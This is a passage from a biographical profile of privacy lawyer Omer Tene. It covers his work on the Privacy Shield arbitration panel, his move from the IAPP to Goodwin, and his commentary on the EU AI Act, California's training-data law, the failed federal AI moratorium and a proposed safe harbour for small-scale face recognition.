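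He sometimes took sides in his comments. Asked about foreign laws that force companies to store data locally, he praised the internet for escaping "heavy-handed" rules. His forecasts were sometimes wrong. In August 2018 he thought a federal privacy law in the United States might even be "a likely development this year", but Congress did not pass one that year.

### The Privacy Shield panel

That forecast appeared in The Register's *Two years later and it still sucks* (2018), which also identified him as a member of the EU-US Privacy Shield's arbitration panel. From August 2016, the Shield let European companies send personal data freely to American companies that certified that they complied with a set of privacy principles. It replaced Safe Harbor, which the Court of Justice of the European Union had struck down in October 2015.

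Arbitration was a last resort for Europeans who believed a company had broken its promises and had not got a full remedy elsewhere. The IAPP's *Who are these Shield arbitrators* describes the procedure. The US Department of Commerce and the European Commission jointly chose the arbitrators, who served renewable three-year terms. When a dispute called for a single arbitrator, both sides received the same five names. If they could not agree on one, each struck out two and ranked the other three. The participating companies paid for the system through a fund, contributing according to their revenue.

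An arbitrator could order a company to let the person see the data, or to correct, delete or return it. The award was binding, but it could not include damages, costs or lawyers' fees, according to BCLP's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanisms Under the Privacy Shield*. It also set no precedent for other complaints.

The first 16 arbitrators started around September 2017, when Hunton & Williams' *Lisa Sotto Selected as Arbitrator for the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* (2017) announced the selection of one of the firm's partners. The group included Gabe Maldoff, a former Westin fellow still in his twenties. Tene probably joined in a later round, since the IAPP's article on the first group includes an interview with Maldoff but does not mention Tene, its own vice president. No dispute had yet reached the panel, and Tene's profiles mention the appointment but no cases.

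By August 2018 members of the European Parliament wanted the European Commission to suspend the Shield. Tene defended it, though he was a member of the panel and so not a detached observer. He replied to critics who called enforcement weak that, as far as he knew, European regulators had not referred a single complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. On surveillance, he doubted that "the heart of the matter" would be resolved, because American intelligence agencies would not change how they worked for a trade arrangement. He expected the European Commission to accept this and keep the Shield going.

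He was right about the Commission, but the Court of Justice of the European Union could overrule it. Maximillian Schrems, the Austrian who had earlier tried to get his file from Facebook, had challenged the company's transfers of his data to the United States. The court's *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020), issued on 16 July, declared the Commission's decision approving the Shield invalid. The court found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against the authorities in American courts. It also found that the Shield's ombudsperson for surveillance complaints did not make up for this, because nothing guaranteed that the office was independent or could bind the intelligence services.

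Better arbitration could not have saved the Shield, because the arbitrators dealt only with companies. More than 5,000 American companies had relied on it. The court left in place standard contractual clauses, another common legal basis for transfers, but companies now had to check whether the receiving country's law allowed the recipient to honour them. The Shield's successor, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, kept the same kind of arbitration.

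### His departure

The IAPP (2021) announced on 4 October 2021 that Tene was leaving for Goodwin. In Bryant's *Caitlin Fennessy to lead as IAPP VP, chief knowledge officer*, the association's president, Trevor Hughes, credited him with building the research center, mentoring its fellows and raising the association's standing in the global privacy debate. Hughes was praising a departing senior colleague, and his claim about the research center is the easiest to confirm. Tene said he was proudest of his team, whose former fellows had gone on to senior jobs in companies, law firms and civil society.

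He also spoke of a "whirlwind of growth" that had brought the IAPP to 70,000 members. It had about 26,000 in April 2017, so roughly four-fifths of the increase since his early interview with NHBR came in the last four and a half years. During that time the GDPR took effect, a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and California passed a new privacy law. In a 2017 survey by the IAPP and the accountancy firm EY, half of the American companies said complying with the GDPR was driving their privacy programmes. Tene's research may have helped the association make use of this demand, but most of the demand would have existed without him.

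Caitlin Fennessy, who had run the 2019 count of data protection officers, succeeded him. She had joined the IAPP that year after a decade at the US Department of Commerce's International Trade Administration, where she became director of the Privacy Shield programme. As a senior Westin fellow, Tene kept a link to the IAPP, which lists him as a speaker in a session on managing AI vendors at its 2026 Global Summit.

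## What does he do at Goodwin, and what has he said about AI law?

Tene started as a partner in Goodwin's Boston office on 1 October 2021, according to *Goodwin Adds Industry Vet, Wilson Attys To Privacy Bench*, a report by the legal news service Law360 (Grande, 2021). He had last worked at a law firm as a young associate. Goodwin (2021) said he was one of 12 privacy lawyers it had hired that year, about half of the team.

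Explaining the move to Bryant, who reported it for the IAPP, he said a "perfect storm" was brewing. European regulators were enforcing the GDPR, the US Federal Trade Commission had become "activist", American states were passing their own privacy laws, and governments were starting to plan rules for AI. Fines had also grown, with Luxembourg's regulator fining Amazon €746 million that July and Ireland's fining WhatsApp €225 million in September.

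Tene told Grande that the IAPP had put him at the centre of a network of policymakers, regulators and privacy officers from hundreds of companies, and that "those are assets that I will leverage in private practice". He also said he had spent more than a decade on the sidelines, as a professor and then at the IAPP, though his Israeli consultancy had advised multinationals while he taught.

In July 2026, Goodwin's webinar notice *State AI Laws Are Coming Fast and Furious* (2026) still listed him as a partner. Gabe Maldoff, the former Westin fellow who is now also a Goodwin partner, was another of the listed speakers.

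### Clients

Tene's Goodwin profile describes his clients without naming them. Several wanted help with China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect a month after he joined the firm. He also advised a software company on China's privacy, security and telecoms rules, and a data broker of some kind (the profile calls it a "data intermediary") on offering its services there.

Tene also worked on the processor version of binding corporate rules for another client, which provides data governance services. Binding corporate rules are one set of privacy rules that a corporate group writes for all its offices. Once European regulators approve them, the group can send personal data from Europe to its offices elsewhere.

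He helped a technology platform set the terms for giving scientists access to its data. He and Polonetsky had discussed a similar problem, consent to research, in *Big Data for All*.

The most delicate matter on the list is probably his work for an app developer that was selling technology to police departments. He advised the developer on "privacy by design", which means building protections into a product from the start. Goodwin doesn't describe the app or the protections, so it is impossible to tell how much his advice helped the people whose data the police would see.

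Other clients included a cannabis company that had to comply with American health privacy law and a venture capital firm investing in cryptocurrency businesses. None of the listed matters mentions AI. Goodwin says the directories Legal 500, Chambers USA and Best Lawyers recognise him for privacy work.

Most of his published work on AI law explains a statute to businesses and advises them how to prepare for it. Goodwin states at the foot of its client notes that some jurisdictions may consider them advertising. He argues for a change in the law only in an essay on face recognition.

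It is not entirely clear who wrote Goodwin's two client notes from the summer of 2025. They have no byline and list Tene, fellow partner Bethany Withers and associate Reema Moussa as contacts. Stanford CIS reposts both under Tene's name alone. But it also credits him alone with the face recognition essay, which has a second author on the IAPP's site, so its bylines are weak evidence that he wrote the notes by himself.

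### The EU AI Act

Tene spoke about the European Union's AI Act at a privacy conference in May 2022, when it was still a draft. In September 2023 he and another Goodwin partner wrote about it for Law360 in *EU Act Will Have Sweeping Implications For AI Use* (Scott and Tene, 2023). They expected the Act to pass "toward the end of this year" and noted that it was arriving just as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had made AI policy a public issue.

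The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Goodwin's *Primer on the EU AI Act* (2023), an unsigned guide from the month before, sets out the draft's three levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses, such as national social scoring.
- **High risk.** Most of the duties apply here, to AI used in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and immigration. A provider must assess and register its system before launch, then test it, manage its risks, document it and keep monitoring it.
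- **Minimal or low risk.** Much of the market belongs here, and the draft put chatbots in this group. The European Parliament had added separate duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many chatbots run.

The Act matters to Goodwin's American clients because it can apply to a system that a company builds and runs entirely outside the EU, if the company intends the output for use there. A Boston firm that used software to rank applicants for jobs at its Paris office, for example, would have to comply. In a later note, for which Tene was one of three contacts, Goodwin (2024) put the fine for breaking most of the Act's requirements at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with the lower figure applying to small and medium-sized firms.

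The forecast in the Law360 article was nearly right. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

IAPP's *EU AI Act Comprehensive* (2025) lists him, Maldoff and two lawyers from other firms as the speakers at an all-day workshop in Boston in September 2025 on complying with the Act. Two months later, on 19 November, the European Commission proposed changing the Act and delaying part of it, according to The Privacy Advisor Podcast, which the IAPP produces. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026). The amendment took effect in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Any workshop attendees preparing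 high-risk systems therefore had well over a year longer to comply than they had expected.

### California's law on training data

In the United States, most AI laws come from the states. California's Assembly Bill 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

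Goodwin (2025) explained the law to clients in June 2025, about six months before it took effect. It mainly warned that the law would reach far more companies than OpenAI and Google. The law also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use, including by fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. A retailer that fine-tunes a free model to answer its customers' questions could therefore have to account for the training data. The law also applies to systems released or modified since 1 January 2022, four years before it took effect.

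Such a retailer would find it hard to comply because it did not collect the original data, and whoever did may have copied it from millions of web pages without recording who owned what. Goodwin advised companies to audit their training data, keep a register of their datasets and involve lawyers early, so that they could comply without giving away trade secrets. As a law firm, Goodwin has an interest in telling companies to involve lawyers, but the law is vague enough to justify the advice.

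AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" but does not define how detailed it must be. Tene had faced the same difficulty in *Big Data for All*, when he tried to separate a company's criteria from its secret formula.

The first companies to comply disclosed very little. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares the statements that OpenAI and Anthropic posted in response to the law. Both companies addressed the required categories, but neither identified any dataset. OpenAI wrote, for example, that its data included "data that may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain. If California accepts summaries like these, the law will threaten trade secrets much less than industry groups feared, but the public will also learn much less than the law's title, the Training Data Transparency Act, suggests.

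Elon Musk's company xAI instead sued on 29 December 2025, arguing among other things that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets (Goodwin, 2026). On 5 March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed. Outside briefs were due in July 2026 and a ruling was expected later in the year, according to CAIDP's guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

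### The 99 to 1 vote

When Goodwin published its note on AB 2013, Congress was considering a measure that would have overridden the law. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The next note, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, which Stanford lists as Tene's, describes how a compromise failed. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz cut the moratorium to five years and tied it to $500 million in new federal funding, so a state that regulated AI would risk only its share of that money. They also exempted general laws on matters such as children's online safety, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics expected years of litigation over that phrase. Blackburn then withdrew her support,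 saying the measure would let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and both senators voted to remove it.

Goodwin (2025) described the episode as part of an unresolved argument between people who want one national rule and people who want states to respond quickly to new harms, and did not say whether the Senate was right. It concluded that businesses should prepare for a wave of state laws, beginning with one in Texas that would take effect on 1 January 2026.

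That advice has been good so far. Inside Privacy reported that Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July 2025 without the moratorium. He later issued an executive order intended to curb state AI laws. By June 2026 the order had not displaced those laws, and state legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills that year, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). A bipartisan draft in Congress would override some state laws on AI development for three years but leave most other state AI laws in place.

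Preparing early also carried a risk, however, because the law could change. In 2026 Colorado replaced its law on AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, the best-known state law of its kind, before many companies had much experience with it. The new version drops many of the old requirements for internal governance and focuses on making companies tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the results. Goodwin thinks the new liability rules will still push companies towards similar internal procedures, in which case the early work was not wasted.

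### Recognising a face among a hundred

Tene argues for his own position in *Recognize this*, an essay he wrote with Lars Oleson, the chief executive of Xailient. The IAPP published it as opinion some time after the Senate vote. The essay begins with a dog that can find its owner among ten or twenty people in a park but could not pick her out of a million. Nobody regards the dog as a threat to privacy, and Tene and Oleson think the law should treat some machines the same way.

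Specialists usually divide biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or voices, into two kinds. A one-to-one system checks whether a person is who she claims to be, as an iPhone does when it unlocks. A one-to-many system compares a stranger's face with a large database to find out who he is. Tene and Oleson want the law to recognise a category in between, "one-to-a-few".

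Their example is a video doorbell. The family enrols its members, and the doorbell stores a compressed "face-print" of each. When someone rings, the doorbell makes a face-print of the visitor and compares it with the stored ones. If it finds a match, it can unlock the door. Otherwise it reports an unknown visitor, even if the same neighbour has called many times before. The doorbell does all of this itself, without sending the face to a company's servers. If the police seized it and showed it a line-up of eight strangers, it would normally report eight unknown visitors.

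The authors propose a safe harbour that would protect a company from liability if its system met certain conditions. The system could match only people who had consented, in a group of 100 or fewer. It would have to work on the device and could not link its data to other systems. They chose 100 partly because 89 per cent of American businesses have fewer than 100 employees. Nearly 99 per cent of households have fewer than seven members, so a doorbell would need to match far fewer people.

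They want to solve a real legal problem. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers information "used to identify" a person, and companies have spent years in court over what that phrase means. The size of the group also matters, since a device that can recognize only six faces is a poor tool for mass surveillance.

The proposal is weaker on people outside the group. The doorbell has to scan a neighbour's face to conclude that she is unknown, and she has not consented to that. The essay's answer is that the device cannot name her. That protects her identity, but she may also object to the scan itself, and the essay doesn't settle whether she should have a say.

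The ban on linking data is also important. Tene warned about re-identification in 2011, and here he and Oleson accept that someone could identify a person by combining a small device's data with other databases. Their remedy is to limit consent to a stated purpose. For instance, a homeowner might let her phone's location show that she had left without locking the door, but not let anyone combine that location with her face-print. Tene relies on consent more here than he did in 2013, perhaps because a household can easily decide whom to enrol in a doorbell.

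Oleson's company, Xailient, would benefit from the change. The essay gives his job but does not explain that Xailient sells face recognition that runs inside cameras. Xailient's *Privacy-safe Face Recognition* offers it for smart homes, where the safe harbour might well apply. The company also offers it to casinos, to follow gamblers who play without a loyalty card and to keep out people the casino has banned. A casino could easily have more than 100 people to recognise, and a banned gambler is unlikely to consent, so the proposal as written would probably not protect that use.

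### Talks in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the IAPP released a podcast interview with Tene about the year ahead. According to Goodwin, it covered geopolitics, state laws on privacy and AI, children's privacy and safety, and digital reform in the EU. The published summary doesn't include his predictions. He had written about some of the same themes three years earlier, in a column that the IAPP lists as "Crystal ball privacy in 2023: US states, kids and AI".

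In March he turned to the more practical question of how a company should buy AI from a supplier. IAPP's *The Essential AI Vendor Management Playbook* (2026) describes his panel in Washington with the privacy chiefs of the New York Times Company and the broadcaster TelevisaUnivision. They were to cover what to check before choosing a product, what to put in the contract, and which questions a company should answer in writing before it builds AI into its work. For example, a business buying a tool to summarise customers' phone calls would want to know whether the supplier could also use the recordings to train its own models.

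The July webinar was again about state laws, this time with in-house lawyers from the shoe company New Balance and the fitness-tracker maker WHOOP. Its topics included chatbots, hiring, and safety requirements for the most advanced models. No statement by Tene on catastrophic risk from advanced AI has been found.
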